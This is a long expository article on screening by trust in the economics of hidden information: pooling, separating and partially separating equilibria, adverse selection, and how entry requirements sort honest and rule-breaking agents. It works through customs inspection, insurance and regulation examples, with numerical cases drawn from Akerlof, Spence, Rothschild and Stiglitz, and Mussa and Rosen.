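# Screening agents by trust: pooling and separating equilibria and their effect on aggregate compliance

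## What do pooling, separating and screening by trust mean?

Screening by trust is a way for an authority to govern people when it cannot tell who would follow the rules anyway and who would break them for gain. The authority offers lighter treatment to anyone who accepts a certain condition, and tries to set the condition so that only the rule-followers find it worth accepting. The ideas come from the economics of hidden information and apply to customs services, insurers, online platforms and many kinds of regulator.

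Suppose a customs office receives one shipment a month from each of a thousand importers and has enough staff to open one shipment in five. Eight hundred of the importers always declare their goods correctly, and the other two hundred smuggle when smuggling pays. Each importer knows which group it belongs to, but the office knows only the proportions. If the office picks shipments at random, it opens 200 a month, and about 160 of those belong to importers who never smuggle.

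One in five is a generous assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. *EU customs*, an article on European Commission figures in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, reports 387,588 inspections for product compliance in 2025 among nearly six billion items entering the EU market. That is 65 inspections per million items, down from 203 in 2022. Customs offices also carry out other kinds of controls, but they clearly cannot inspect everything.

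### Principals, types and friction

The customs office is the *principal*, which sets the rules and carries out the checks. The importers are the *agents*. An agent's *type* is a private characteristic that affects how it will behave, in this case its readiness to smuggle. Because the principal cannot observe types, it faces a problem of *hidden information*.

An importer of the *trusted type* gains little or nothing from breaking the rule, while an importer of the *adversarial type* does gain and complies only when the expected penalty exceeds that gain. Suppose smuggling a shipment is worth €10,000 and the fine is €40,000. If customs inspects one shipment in five, the expected fine is €8,000, so the adversarial importer smuggles. If customs inspects one in three, the expected fine is about €13,300, so the same importer declares everything. The higher inspection rate changes the importer's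 conduct but not its type, and a principal can sometimes change conduct in this way without knowing the type.

Hidden information does particular harm when agents choose for themselves whether to take up an offer. If the office announced fewer inspections for any importer who asked, every smuggler would ask, while some honest importers with little at stake would not bother. The group with light treatment would then contain a larger share of smugglers than the population does. This is *adverse selection*: terms that suit the average agent attract, disproportionately, the agents the principal least wants. (Akerlof, Spence, and Rothschild and Stiglitz are the economists who worked out what it does to markets.)

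*Governance friction* is any burden the principal places on an agent, such as an inspection, a form, a delay at the dock, an identity check or a limit on permitted actions. Friction can deter smugglers, but it also takes up honest importers' time and money, which is why a principal would want to vary it. A *lane* is a package of treatment an agent can receive. The *fast lane* has few checks and the *standard lane* has more. The *entry requirement* is the one-off friction an agent must bear to get into the fast lane.

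The European Union wrote such a scheme into law in a customs reform that entered into force in September 2026. Authorities are introducing the reform gradually, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026). The European Parliament's press release *Deal reached on Union Customs Code reform* describes the scheme, called "trust and check". A company undergoes thorough vetting and gives customs authorities access to its electronic systems. In exchange, they check its shipments less often and allow it more flexibility in paying duties. According to the Council of the EU's *Modernising the EU customs union*, these traders will in some cases be able to release goods onto the EU market with no active customs intervention, while other firms can keep the simplifications that come with the older status of authorised economic operator.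 Firms with neither status in effect form a third group.

A fast lane can still include checks. *Fewer physical and documentary controls* (2016), guidance on the older status from Spain's tax agency, the Agencia Tributaria, says that customs may still inspect an approved operator's consignment in response to a specific threat.

### Who moves first

The office can learn about importers' types in two ways, which differ in who moves first. In *screening*, the uninformed party moves first. The office publishes its lanes and their terms, and each importer picks one. In *signalling*, the informed party moves first. An importer might, unasked, pay an outside auditor to certify its warehouse and send the office the certificate, hoping for gentler treatment. Stiglitz and Weiss distinguish the two in the same way in *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models*, as does Rasmusen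 (2005) in *Signalling*, a textbook chapter whose main example is a worker who may acquire education to impress employers. "Trust and check" is screening, since the authorities fix the terms before any trader applies.

The order matters because it determines who has to guess. An importer choosing from a published menu knows what each choice will bring, while one that submits an unrequested certificate has to guess how the office will interpret it. That interpretation can greatly affect the outcome. In the simplest of Rasmusen's examples, the same workers, with the same abilities and costs of education, can end up with either of two outcomes. If employers believe that educated workers are able, the able workers get an education and the others do not. If employers believe that education has no connection with ability, nobody gets an education, and the belief is never corrected because employers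 never see an educated worker.

### Pooling, separation and the cases in between

Both situations are *equilibria*, which means that no party could do better by changing only its own choice, and that the principal's beliefs fit the choices it observes.

In a *pooling equilibrium* all types make the same choice, so the choice reveals nothing about type. To the customs office, any importer still has a one in five chance of being a smuggler. *Adversarial Data Modeling in Epidemiology* (2026) contains a public health example in which people tell a health authority whether they are following its rules. If everyone who is not following them does better by lying, everyone reports full compliance, and the reports leave the authority's estimate unchanged.

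An office that opens a fast lane still pools the importers if all thousand join it or if none do. Pooling can also be expensive. In one variant of Rasmusen's example, every worker pays for an education because employers would take an uneducated worker for one of the less able, and every worker then receives the same average wage. The customs equivalent would be a port where every importer buys the auditor's certificate for fear that the office would distrust an importer without it. All the importers would bear the friction, and the office would learn nothing from the certificates.

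In a *separating equilibrium*, different types make different choices, so the choice reveals the type. The eight hundred honest importers enter the fast lane and the two hundred smugglers stay out, so the office can infer an importer's type from its lane. Separation can also attract the wrong type. *KRNC* (2019), a paper on computer networks that anyone may join, calls a separating equilibrium "adversarially biased" if an agent's decision to join makes it more likely that an attacker has corrupted it. A fast lane would be adversarially biased if the vetting were so tedious that only smugglers thought it worthwhile.

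*Partial separation* is an equilibrium in which some members of one type imitate the other and the rest do not. Suppose that 50 of the 200 smugglers accept the entry requirement alongside the honest importers. The fast lane now holds 850 importers, of whom about 6 per cent are smugglers, compared with 20 per cent in the population. The office knows that all 150 importers in the standard lane are smugglers, but it cannot be certain about anyone in the fast lane. Something must keep the number of imitators at 50. Smugglers may differ, so that only 50 expect to gain enough to make meeting the requirement worthwhile. Or the office may inspect the fast lane more heavily as imitators arrive, until the next smuggler would gain nothing by joining.

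### Two conditions for separation

Any scheme that separates the types has to meet two conditions. The first is *incentive compatibility*, which Rasmusen also calls self-selection: each type must prefer the option meant for it to the option meant for another type. At the customs office, honest importers must find the fast lane worth its entry requirement, and smugglers must not. *Institutional Screening and the Sustainability of Conditional Cooperation* (2023) includes the same condition in its model of a society where some people cooperate if they expect enough others to do so and the rest never cooperate. An institution can set up a special zone with an entry fee, or sell a label, and the scheme works only if the conditional cooperators are willing to pay and the non-cooperators are not. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI agents that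 advertise their abilities to one another. Separation is possible when an agent would lose more than it gained by keeping up an exaggerated claim.

A fee that burdens everyone equally will often fail this test. Rasmusen points out that if education were equally burdensome for all workers, the less able would imitate the able. The customs office arguably has a harder problem, because light inspection is worth more to a smuggler than to an honest firm, so smugglers would be more willing to pay any given fee. The entry requirement therefore has to burden smugglers more than honest firms. Access to a company's electronic records is a plausible candidate, since a firm with accurate books has less to fear from it than a firm with false ones.

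The second condition, *participation*, is that each type must prefer taking part, on the terms meant for it, to leaving. An importer can leave by giving up importing, moving to another port or landing its goods where there is no customs post. A principal may deliberately drop the condition for agents it would be glad to lose, but it can also lose honest agents this way without intending to.

There is evidence that friction affects how many take part. Fernandes, Hillberry and Mendoza Alcántara (2021), in *Trade Effects of Customs Reform*, studied an Albanian reform that sharply reduced physical inspections of imports. To isolate the effect of inspection, they used near-random variation in which shipments the authorities inspected. Fewer inspections significantly increased imports. The result concerns the volume of trade and doesn't show how honest the additional trade was, but it means that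 a customs office cannot treat the set of importers as fixed when it decides how much to inspect.

### Three meanings of trust

When a customs officer calls an importer "trusted", the officer could be describing the importer's actual type, meaning that it has no wish to smuggle. The officer could also be describing the office's belief about that type, which is a probability that changes with the evidence, or the importer's status, which is a certificate that the office has granted and can withdraw. The word is similarly ambiguous in computer security. A post on the blog Financial Cryptography distinguishes a property that designers assume a component has, a property that it actually has, and a property whose absence would cause real security problems, and concludes that none of these implies any of the others.

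The same is true at the port. The 50 imitators in the fast lane have trusted status without being honest, while an honest importer can lack it, for example because it is small and has no compliance department. The law firm King & Spalding expects something similar from the EU reform. In its assessment, "trust and check" will probably favour a relatively small group of well-resourced traders and may disadvantage firms that are unable or unwilling, partly because of the cost, to meet the transparency requirements.

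A customs office's belief about a company can also come to differ from the company's official status over time. The European Parliament says that, under the new EU rules, customs authorities may suspend, revoke or annul the status of companies that repeatedly ignore the law. An office's opinion of a company may fall at the first offence, well before the office has grounds to change its status. Revocation changes how the company is treated but not its type. "Trusted type" here always refers to the agent's real disposition, so a smuggler with a certificate is an adversarial type with fast-lane status.

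### Counting compliance

*Aggregate compliance* is the number of agents in the whole population who follow the rule. It is easy to confuse with the compliance rate, the share of participating agents who follow it, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that the office sorts nobody and simply imposes much heavier paperwork on every importer:

| | Importers taking part | Importers who comply | Compliance rate |
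|---|---|---|---|
| Light paperwork | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Heavy paperwork | 600 | 570 | 95% |

The paperwork has driven away 170 smugglers and 230 honest importers. The compliance rate has risen by fifteen points, but aggregate compliance has fallen by 230. An office that published only the rate would appear to have improved compliance.

It may still have had one, depending on what it wants and where the others went. If the 170 smugglers have left the trade, smuggling has dropped from 200 shipments a month to 30, and an office that cares only about contraband might accept the loss of honest trade. If they now land their goods on an unguarded beach, the smuggling continues where nobody counts it. Aggregate compliance leaves out everyone who has gone, because an importer that no longer makes declarations is not following the rule on declarations. A principal that wants to measure harm has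 to count violations as well.

The opposite can also happen. If lighter paperwork brought 300 new importers to the original port and 200 of them complied, the compliance rate would fall from 80 to 77 per cent, while the number of compliant importers would rise from 800 to 1,000.

Separating the types does not by itself raise compliance. Under perfect separation, the office can identify the 200 smugglers, but if it still opens only one in five of their shipments, the expected fine remains €8,000, smuggling is still profitable, and aggregate compliance stays at 800. Full compliance is possible under pooling. In the example, an office with enough staff to open a third of all shipments would deter every smuggler without ever identifying them.

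Results from actual programmes may not measure either achievement. In Belize, where the 25 largest importers faced a customs intervention rate of 60 per cent between 2012 and 2014, the government introduced a trusted trader programme with help from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. UNCTAD's *Authorized Economic Operators* reports, as its main result, a 46 per cent decrease in the intervention rate from 2011 to 2017. This reduction in friction is probably welcome, but it could have occurred whether importers complied more, less or as much as before.

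## What did the economics of adverse selection establish?

Economists first worked out the theory of adverse selection for markets, where hidden information leads to lost trades, wasted education and missing insurance cover. The central papers date from the 1970s, and George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for this work (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001). The papers contain little about enforcing rules, but they established when different types of agent will choose differently and who bears the cost when they do. A regulator that wants to sort agents needs to know both.

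### How a market unravels

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates adverse selection with second-hand cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price reflects average quality, so the owners of the best cars would rather keep them than sell.

A numerical version of Akerlof's model shows that adverse selection can stop trade entirely. Suppose that used cars are worth between nothing and €2,000 to their owners, with all values equally common, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. Buyers who expect an average car, worth €1,000 to its owner, will pay up to €1,500. At that price, owners whose cars are worth more than €1,500 withdraw, the average drops to €750, and buyers will now pay no more than €1,125. More owners then withdraw, and the price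 falls by another quarter each round. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average half the price to their owners and three-quarters of it to buyers, so nobody buys.

Akerlof treated this loss as part of the cost of dishonesty, which includes both the money that cheated buyers lose and the legitimate business that never takes place because buyers cannot identify the honest sellers. In the example, that business would have been worth an average of €500 per car.

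Markets with hidden quality do not always collapse. If the worst car were worth €1,000 to its owner, every owner would be willing to sell at €2,000, and buyers could accept that price because the average car would be worth €2,250 to them. Such a market collapses only if the range of quality is wide enough and the gain from trade is small enough.

Akerlof's main real-world example was medical insurance for people over 65. As the premium rises, healthier people drop out, which raises the average cost of insuring those who remain. In a 1956 survey of American families, 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 per cent of those over 65. This gap fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because most medical insurance came through group schemes tied to employment, so many people would have lost their cover on retiring, whatever their health.

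Akerlof also saw this as an argument for Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. Every older person might be willing to pay the expected cost of their own care, yet no private insurer could afford to offer a policy, because it would attract too many bad risks. A scheme that enrols everyone cannot lose its good risks, and a regulator that can compel participation has the same advantage over a private insurer.

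### Signals that cost the types differently

The owner of a good car would gain if they could prove its quality. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) examined when such proof is possible, using a model in which workers try to prove their ability through education. A less able worker produces 1 for an employer and an able worker produces 2, regardless of education. Obtaining *y* units of education costs a less able worker *y* and an able worker *y*/2, counting effort as well as money.

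Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the threshold raises a worker's wage by 1, and it costs a less able worker *y*\* but an able worker only *y*\*/2. Less able workers therefore stay below the threshold if *y*\* is above 1, and able workers reach it if *y*\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two groups, and what employers then observe confirms their beliefs.

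The difference in cost is necessary for separation, but Spence pointed out that it is not sufficient. If education came only in blocks of one unit or three, one unit would not deter the less able and three would be too costly for the able. A customs office could have the same difficulty if it could require only a short form or a full audit.

The model has infinitely many separating equilibria, and some are worse than others. An education threshold of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1, but it costs each able worker 0.95 instead of 0.55. Similar groups can also end up with different thresholds. In Spence's example, employers require 1.1 of men and 1.9 of women, although ability and the cost of education are distributed identically in both groups. The difference can persist because each group's results confirm what employers believe about that group. A customs office could likewise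 keep demanding more documents from one country's importers than from another's when both are equally honest.

In 1987 Cho and Kreps proposed the intuitive criterion, a rule for discarding some equilibria. When employers see an unexpected level of education, they should consider who could gain by choosing it. Suppose the threshold is 1.8 and a worker arrives with 1.2. A less able worker could not gain from this even at the top wage, because 2 minus 1.2 is 0.8, which is less than the 1 available without education. Employers should therefore conclude that the worker is able and pay 2. The same argument rules out every threshold above 1, so able workers end up getting just enough education to deter imitation. This is the least costly separating equilibrium, and Azevedo and Gottlieb note in *Perfect Competition in Markets with Adverse Selection* (2017) that several other theories also lead to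 it in standard models where types are ordered along a single dimension.

The criterion also eliminates pooling, even when pooling would leave everyone better off. Suppose that only one worker in five is less able, and that nobody gets an education. Everyone earns the average product, 1.8. An able worker could then acquire 0.3 units of education, which a less able worker would not do even for a wage of 2, and be slightly better off. Once other able workers follow, the wage for uneducated workers falls, and the process ends in separation. Able workers then keep 1.5 after paying for their education and less able workers earn 1, both less than the 1.8 they earned in the pool, although nobody has acted irrationally. The criterion restricts what employers may believe, but it is not evidence that real employers reason this way.

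### Why competing insurers cannot pool

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, studied screening by competing insurers. Each contract sets a premium and an amount of cover, and customers choose among the contracts. Customers know their own risk, but insurers know only how common each level of risk is. New insurers can enter freely, and each customer may hold only one policy. A set of contracts is an equilibrium if no contract in it loses money and any contract added to it would lose money.

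Suppose customers have wealth of 100 and may lose 64 of it. The probability of loss is 0.5 for high-risk customers and 0.25 for low-risk customers. Everyone values wealth by its square root, which makes them averse to risk. An uninsured low-risk customer has a 0.75 chance of keeping 100, whose square root is 10, and a 0.25 chance of keeping only 36, whose square root is 6. The average square root is 9, so the gamble is as good as having 81 for certain. For a high-risk customer the average is 8, which is as good as having 64 for certain.

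Full insurance at a fair premium, equal to the expected loss, would cost a high-risk customer 32 and a low-risk customer 16, leaving them with 68 and 84 whether or not they suffered a loss. An insurer that could tell the two types apart would offer these two contracts.

Now suppose that the insurer cannot tell high risks from low risks, that 90 per cent of customers are low risks, and that everyone buys full cover at a premium of 17.6, which just covers the average cost. Every customer then has 82.4 for certain. A rival offers 50 of cover for 13. Low risks find this contract as good as a certain 83.4, so they switch. High risks find it only as good as a certain 79.8, so they stay. The rival pays out an average of 12.5 per customer and makes a profit of 0.5 on each. The first insurer is left with high risks, who pay 17.6 and cost 32, so it has to withdraw the contract.

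Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that a rival can do this to any pooling contract, because the two types are willing to trade wealth in one situation for wealth in the other at different rates. At any given contract in the example, a low risk will give up three times as much wealth as a high risk will in the event of a loss, in return for one more unit when there is no loss. So some small reduction in cover, with a matching cut in the premium, always appeals to low risks and not to high risks. This is the original form of *single crossing*, the condition that one type always needs less compensation than the other for an extra unit of some burden, which here is going without cover. The name comes from the graph, where an indifference curve for one type crosses an indifference curve for the other only once.

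### How the separating pair works

If an equilibrium exists, the two types must therefore hold different contracts. High risks get full cover for 32, because competition drives the premium down to their expected cost. Low risks would like full cover for 16, but high risks would buy that contract too, so it would lose money. Insurers have to reduce the cover in the low-risk contract until high risks no longer want it.

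At the fair low-risk price, *c* units of cover cost 0.25*c*. A high risk who bought them would have 100 − 0.25*c* without a loss and 36 + 0.75*c* with one. The largest safe amount of cover leaves that customer just indifferent between this contract and a certain 68:

½√(100 − 0.25*c*) + ½√(36 + 0.75*c*) = √68

The solution is cover of about 10.5, at a premium of about 2.6, so low risks can insure only about a sixth of their possible loss. They are as well off as they would be with a certain 82.03, whereas full cover at a fair premium would have given them 84. High risks have 68, the same as they would have if there were no low risks in the market, so what the low risks give up benefits nobody. Rothschild and Stiglitz remarked that if high risks admitted what they were, others would gain and nobody would lose, but no individual high risk has any reason to admit it.

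The limit of one policy per customer is essential. A high-risk customer who bought six of the small policies would have 63 of cover for less than 16, about half the fair price. Insurers must therefore know each customer's total cover. A customs office would need similar knowledge about an importer that could register under several names.

### When no equilibrium exists

A rival may still upset the separating pair with a pooling contract. If a share *s* of customers are low risks, full cover at the average cost leaves everyone with 68 + 16*s*. High risks always prefer this to 68. Low risks prefer it to their separating contract once it exceeds 82.03, which happens when they make up more than about 88 per cent of customers. At 90 per cent, an insurer could charge slightly more than 17.6, attract the whole market and make a profit. The contract offering 50 of cover for 13 would then break up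 this pool as before, so no set of contracts lasts and the market has no equilibrium.

The separating pair is vulnerable even when the share of low risks is below 88 per cent. Low risks subsidise high risks through every unit of pooled cover, so they prefer a pooling contract with less cover. The best such contract attracts both types once low risks exceed about 83.5 per cent.

An insurer that can offer two contracts together needs low risks to make up only about 77 per cent of customers to improve on the separating pair. Suppose their share is 80 per cent. The insurer sells high risks full cover for about 30.1, losing 1.9 on each. This better deal makes high risks less tempted by the low risks' contract, so the insurer can raise the low risks' cover from 10.5 to about 17.4. It charges low risks 0.5 more than the fair price to pay for the loss on high risks. Both types are better off than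 with the separating pair, although the low risks gain very little.

Rothschild and Stiglitz found that no equilibrium exists when low-risk customers lose little by pooling with high-risk ones, or lose a lot by separating from them. They lose little by pooling if high-risk customers are few or not much riskier, and they lose a lot by separating if they strongly dislike going without cover. With a continuous range of risks, an equilibrium never exists, because an insurer can always profit from pooling some customers with similar risks.

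They admitted they had no simple explanation for the result, but suggested that it arises because what a customer's choice reveals depends on all the other contracts on offer. An insurer that enters with a new contract relies on the sorting that existing contracts produce, but its entry can drive those contracts out of the market and end the sorting.

### Proposed solutions

One response is to let insurers choose their offers at random, which technically restores an equilibrium. According to Picard (2009), later writers did not find this assumption reasonable, and most theorists instead changed the order of moves or how firms anticipate one another.

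In Charles Wilson's version, which Rothschild and Stiglitz discuss, an entrant expects rivals to withdraw any contract that its entry makes unprofitable. An insurer considering luring low-risk customers out of a pool therefore expects the pool to close and the high-risk customers to follow, which removes the profit. A pooling contract can then last, and where the separating pair fails, the contract that lasts is the one low-risk customers like best. Rothschild and Stiglitz called this a "peculiar halfway house", since firms respond to entry by dropping policies but never by adding them. They also doubted that a single firm in a competitive market would take such reactions into account.

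Miyazaki and Spence applied the same reasoning to insurers that offer several contracts at once, which leads to pairs of contracts in which low risks subsidise high risks. Mimra and Wambach (2011), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for the Wilson Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, made the withdrawal of contracts an explicit stage of the game. They showed that an equilibrium with these subsidised contracts always exists, and that the contracts are efficient given what insurers can know.

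Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko dropped the requirement that insurers know each customer's total cover, and let firms and customers decide what to disclose. An equilibrium again always exists. In it, everyone buys the pooling contract that suits low-risk customers best, and high-risk customers also buy a second, undisclosed policy that brings them to full cover, at a price that is actuarially fair for their risk.

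The table applies these answers to the example in which 90 per cent of customers are low risks. Each figure is the guaranteed wealth that a customer would find equally good.

| Arrangement | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 64.00 | 81.00 |
| Separating pair | 68.00 | 82.03 |
| Full-cover pool | 82.40 | 82.40 |
| Pool that suits low risks best (44 of cover for 12.1) | 77.57 | 82.66 |
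| Same pool, with a top-up for high risks | 77.90 | 82.66 |
| Pair in which low risks subsidise high risks | 76.89 | 82.70 |

Azevedo and Gottlieb's theory predicts the separating pair, even though both types do worse under it than under any of the last four arrangements. In their model, firms and customers take prices as given and each contract has to break even on its own, so one contract cannot subsidize another. To set prices for contracts that nobody buys, they suppose that each has a few customers who buy it regardless and cost the insurer nothing, then let the number of these customers shrink to zero. An equilibrium always exists, even when customers differ in several ways.

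Azevedo and Gottlieb also describe a market of many small firms that approaches this outcome. Each firm can serve only a small part of the market, so none can break the separating pair by attracting everyone into a pool. They acknowledge that the prediction is counterintuitive in the two-type case, because it does not depend on the proportions of the types. One high-risk customer in a million would cut everyone else's cover from 64 to 10.5. They attribute part of this oddity to the assumption of only two types, and do not claim to have settled which theory is right for that case.

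The theories differ mainly in how they assume rival firms respond to one another, and each is more plausible for some markets than for others. Their conclusions about efficiency are more alike, since even in Azevedo and Gottlieb's model government can often improve on the market outcome. In their simulated health insurance market, a rule requiring everyone to buy at least 60 per cent cover brought healthier people into the basic policy and lowered its price. Some customers with more generous policies then switched to it. The rule still raised consumer surplus considerably, though by less than well-designed subsidies could have.

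### One principal and a menu

A customs office has no rival that could lure away its honest importers, so it more closely resembles a single seller or regulator designing a whole menu of options. James Mirrlees analysed a problem of this kind in 1971, in which a government can tax earnings but cannot see ability. Mussa and Rosen's *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978) studies a monopolist that sells different qualities of a product without knowing how much each buyer cares about quality.

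Suppose a seller faces equal numbers of casual and keen buyers. Casual buyers value each unit of quality at €4 and keen buyers at €5, and a product of quality *q* costs *q*²/2 to make. If the seller could tell them apart, it would supply quality 4 to casual buyers for €16 and quality 5 to keen buyers for €25, leaving neither with any gain. If it cannot tell them apart, keen buyers will choose the €16 product, which is worth €20 to them. To sell them quality 5, the seller has to cut its price to €21, so that they gain €4 either way. This gain is an *information rent*, a benefit an agent keeps because the principal cannot see its type and must make honesty worthwhile.

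The seller can reduce the rent by making the casual buyers' product worse. If it lowers that product to quality 3 and charges €12, it earns €0.50 less from each casual buyer. But a keen buyer would now gain only €3 by choosing that product, so the seller can charge €22 for quality 5 and earn €1 more from each keen buyer. The keen buyers' product stays at its efficient quality because casual buyers are not tempted to choose it. If keen buyers outnumbered casual ones by four to one, the seller would do best to serve only keen buyers.

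Regulators face a similar problem with firms whose costs they cannot see. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, derived the best set of prices and subsidies for a regulator that has to rely on the firm's own report. The firm must not make a loss (participation) and must not gain by lying (incentive compatibility). A low-cost firm would like to claim high costs so that it can charge more. The regulator therefore leaves it some profit, and makes firms that report higher costs charge more than their actual cost. Those firms then sell less, so a low-cost firm gains less by imitating them.

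A principal sometimes deliberately gives different types the same treatment because separating them in the way it wants is not incentive compatible. This is called *bunching*. Suppose that buyers in Mussa and Rosen's model value a unit of quality at €6, €7 or €8 and make up 50, 10 and 40 per cent of the market. If the seller weighed only its revenue from each group against the rent left to keener buyers, it would choose qualities of 5, 3 and 8. The middle group would get so little because it is small, and any quality it receives raises the rent of the much larger group above it. But middle buyers would need a discount of at least €14 to take quality 3 instead of 5, and the least keen buyers would accept the lower quality for a discount of €12, so no prices produce the intended sorting. The seller does best by offering the two lower groups the same quality, about 4.7.

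Bunching can extend to every type. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (1988) covers a regulator that knows less about demand than the firm does. When the cost of each extra unit rises with output, the regulator can use the firm's knowledge entirely for the public benefit. When that cost falls with output, the best policy is a single price, whatever the firm reports. This is because the regulator would then want a lower price where demand is higher, but a firm facing high demand has the most to gain from a higher price.

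The best policy also depends on the tools available to the principal. Baron and Myerson's regulator can pay subsidies, which many real regulators cannot. Amador and Bagwell (2022) removed the subsidies in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* and found conditions under which the best policy is a single price cap for every firm. A customs office that cannot pay importers for revealing their type may likewise have less use for an elaborate menu than the original theory implies.

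### What carries over to rule enforcement

In all these models, the burden of separation falls on the type that others want to imitate. Able workers pay for education, low-risk customers go without cover, and casual buyers get a worse product. An enforcement agency usually worries that rule-breakers will pass as honest, so honest agents will usually bear the burden.

The entry requirement for a customs office's fast lane must be heavy enough to deter smugglers, so it depends on what a smuggler would gain from the lane and not directly on how many smugglers there are. The number of smugglers does affect how much an honest importer gains by standing out. If nearly all importers are honest, an office that treats everyone as average already treats them lightly, and separation helps honest importers only a little. As with Spence's workers and the insurance customers, separation is most likely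 to leave everyone worse off when the trusted type is a large majority.

The insurance results also suggest a way to reduce what low risks lose through screening. If an insurer gives high risks a better deal, they have less reason to choose the policy meant for low risks, so the insurer can offer low risks more cover. Similarly, a customs office could make the standard lane less burdensome and then ask less of importers entering the fast lane. Unlike the insurer, it would have to do this without weakening the checks that deter smuggling.

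The problem of non-existent equilibria applies less well to customs. It arises because rival insurers can break up any pool, whereas a customs office with sole authority over its border can keep a pool for as long as it likes. Ports that compete for traffic are more like the insurers, since one port could attract another's honest importers by offering them lighter checks.

The market models also assume that a customer's risk of loss is the same under every contract. This assumption may not hold for enforcement, because a smuggler may comply under one inspection rate and not under another. And when economists say that separation is worse for everyone, they mean everyone in the market. Smuggling also harms people who are neither importers nor customs officers, so a customs office could have good reason to separate importers even if all of them would prefer to be pooled.

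## When does friction make trusted and adversarial agents sort themselves?

An entry requirement separates smugglers from honest importers only if it burdens smugglers more, and how much more depends on how much each group gains from using the fast lane.

### The separation condition

Suppose that being in the fast lane instead of the standard lane is worth *v* to an agent, and that each unit of the entry requirement, such as an hour of paperwork, costs the agent *c*. A requirement of *f* units costs *cf* in total, so the agent enters if *f* is below *v*/*c*. That ratio is the most friction the agent will accept. Writing *a* for the adversarial type and *t* for the trusted type, a requirement separates them if

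*v*ₐ/*c*ₐ ≤ *f* ≤ *v*ₜ/*c*ₜ

Adversaries stay out if the left-hand inequality holds, and trusted agents enter if the right-hand one does. This assumes that an indifferent agent does what the office wants. A suitable *f* exists only if *c*ₐ/*c*ₜ is at least *v*ₐ/*v*ₜ. For example, if adversaries value the fast lane three times as much as trusted agents do, each unit of friction must be at least three times as burdensome to them.

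Sorting is easier in Spence's model of education. Both types of worker get the same pay rise, so any difference in their cost of education leaves room for a threshold that separates them.

*Comparison of Screening Devices* (Yang, Dworczak and Akbarpour, 2024) uses the same ratio to study *ordeals*, burdensome tasks that a public agency sets for people who want a benefit. It shows that the agency needs to know only *v*/*c* to predict an applicant's choices. An ordeal therefore cannot sort people better merely by being more unpleasant, because if the burden per unit, *c*, doubled for everyone, the agency could halve the number of units and get the same result.

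One of their examples shows how an ordeal can admit the wrong people. A population is divided equally into poor, middle-class and rich people, and an agency can afford to give a dollar to two-thirds of them. It most wants to help the poor and least wants to help the rich. A unit of the ordeal costs the poor almost nothing, the rich $1 and the middle class $2. At half a unit, the poor and the rich apply and the middle class does not. No level of difficulty would admit the middle class and exclude the rich.

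### A two-lane example

This example uses invented numbers, with money in arbitrary units. A port has 80 trusted importers and 20 adversarial ones, and its customs office can carry out 20 inspections per period. Each inspection costs the importer 40 in delay and handling, even if the office finds nothing. An inspection always detects a violation, and an importer who has broken the rule also pays a fine of 100.

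The adversarial importers' gains from breaking the rule are spread evenly between 0 and 80. Of the trusted importers, 72 would gain nothing, and the gains of the other 8 are spread evenly between 0 and 20. The office inspects 5 per cent of importers in the fast lane and 80 per cent in the standard lane. If the types separate fully, the office makes 4 inspections in the fast lane and 16 in the standard lane, which is all it can manage.

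An untempted importer expects inspections to cost it 2 in the fast lane and 32 in the standard lane, so the fast lane is worth 30 to it. An adversary that could gain 80 by breaking the rule saves the same 30, and it also expects to net 75 from breaking the rule in the fast lane, where the expected fine is only 5. In the standard lane, the expected fine of 80 would cancel its gain. The fast lane is therefore worth 30 + 75 = 105 to this adversary. More generally, it is worth 30 + (*g* − 5) to any importer whose gain *g* from breaking the rule is between 5 and 80.

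Full separation requires friction that costs adversaries at least 3.5 times as much per unit as it costs trusted importers, since 105 is 3.5 times 30. If a unit costs a trusted importer 1 and an adversary 5, any requirement from 21 to 30 units works. At exactly 3.5 times, only a requirement of 30 units works, and it uses up an untempted importer's entire gain from the fast lane.

The figure of 3.5 depends on the fine and the cost of an inspection. Each avoided inspection saves an honest importer 40, the cost of the inspection. It saves an importer that breaks the rule regardless 140, because that importer also escapes the fine. Moving inspections from one lane to the other does not change this ratio. At inspection rates of 10 and 60 per cent, for instance, the fast lane would be worth 20 to an untempted importer and 70 to the most tempted adversary, which is again 3.5 times as much.

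The office can keep to its announced inspection rates only if importers sort themselves as it expects. If all 100 stayed in the standard lane, 20 inspections would cover only one in five. The fast lane would then save an untempted importer 6, and no importer would accept a requirement of 21 to enter it. Pooling can persist even where separation is possible, because each honest importer's reason to enter depends on the others entering.

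### When the wrong agents enter

The table shows how many importers of each type enter the fast lane when the inspection rates stay at 5 and 80 per cent. Each unit of the requirement costs every trusted importer 1. The last three columns show how many adversaries enter if a unit costs each of them 1, 2 or 5.

| Entry requirement | Trusted entrants | Adversaries, cost 1 | Adversaries, cost 2 | Adversaries, cost 5 |
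|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 16 | 1 |
| 30 | 80 | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| 40 | 2 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 0 |

At a cost ratio of 2, a requirement of 30 units admits every trusted importer and about 11 adversaries. An office that found these adversaries in its fast lane might well raise the requirement, and all 72 untempted importers would leave as soon as it exceeded 30. The importers that gain most from breaking the rule stay longest, even within the trusted group, and at 50 units only the most tempted adversary would enter. This is *reversed sorting*, in which the entry requirement selects the agents that the principal most wants to keep out.

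The office could not maintain an 80 per cent inspection rate after the trusted importers left, since this would take about 79 inspections. If importers foresaw this, the fast lane would lose most of its appeal even to adversaries, and it might end up empty.

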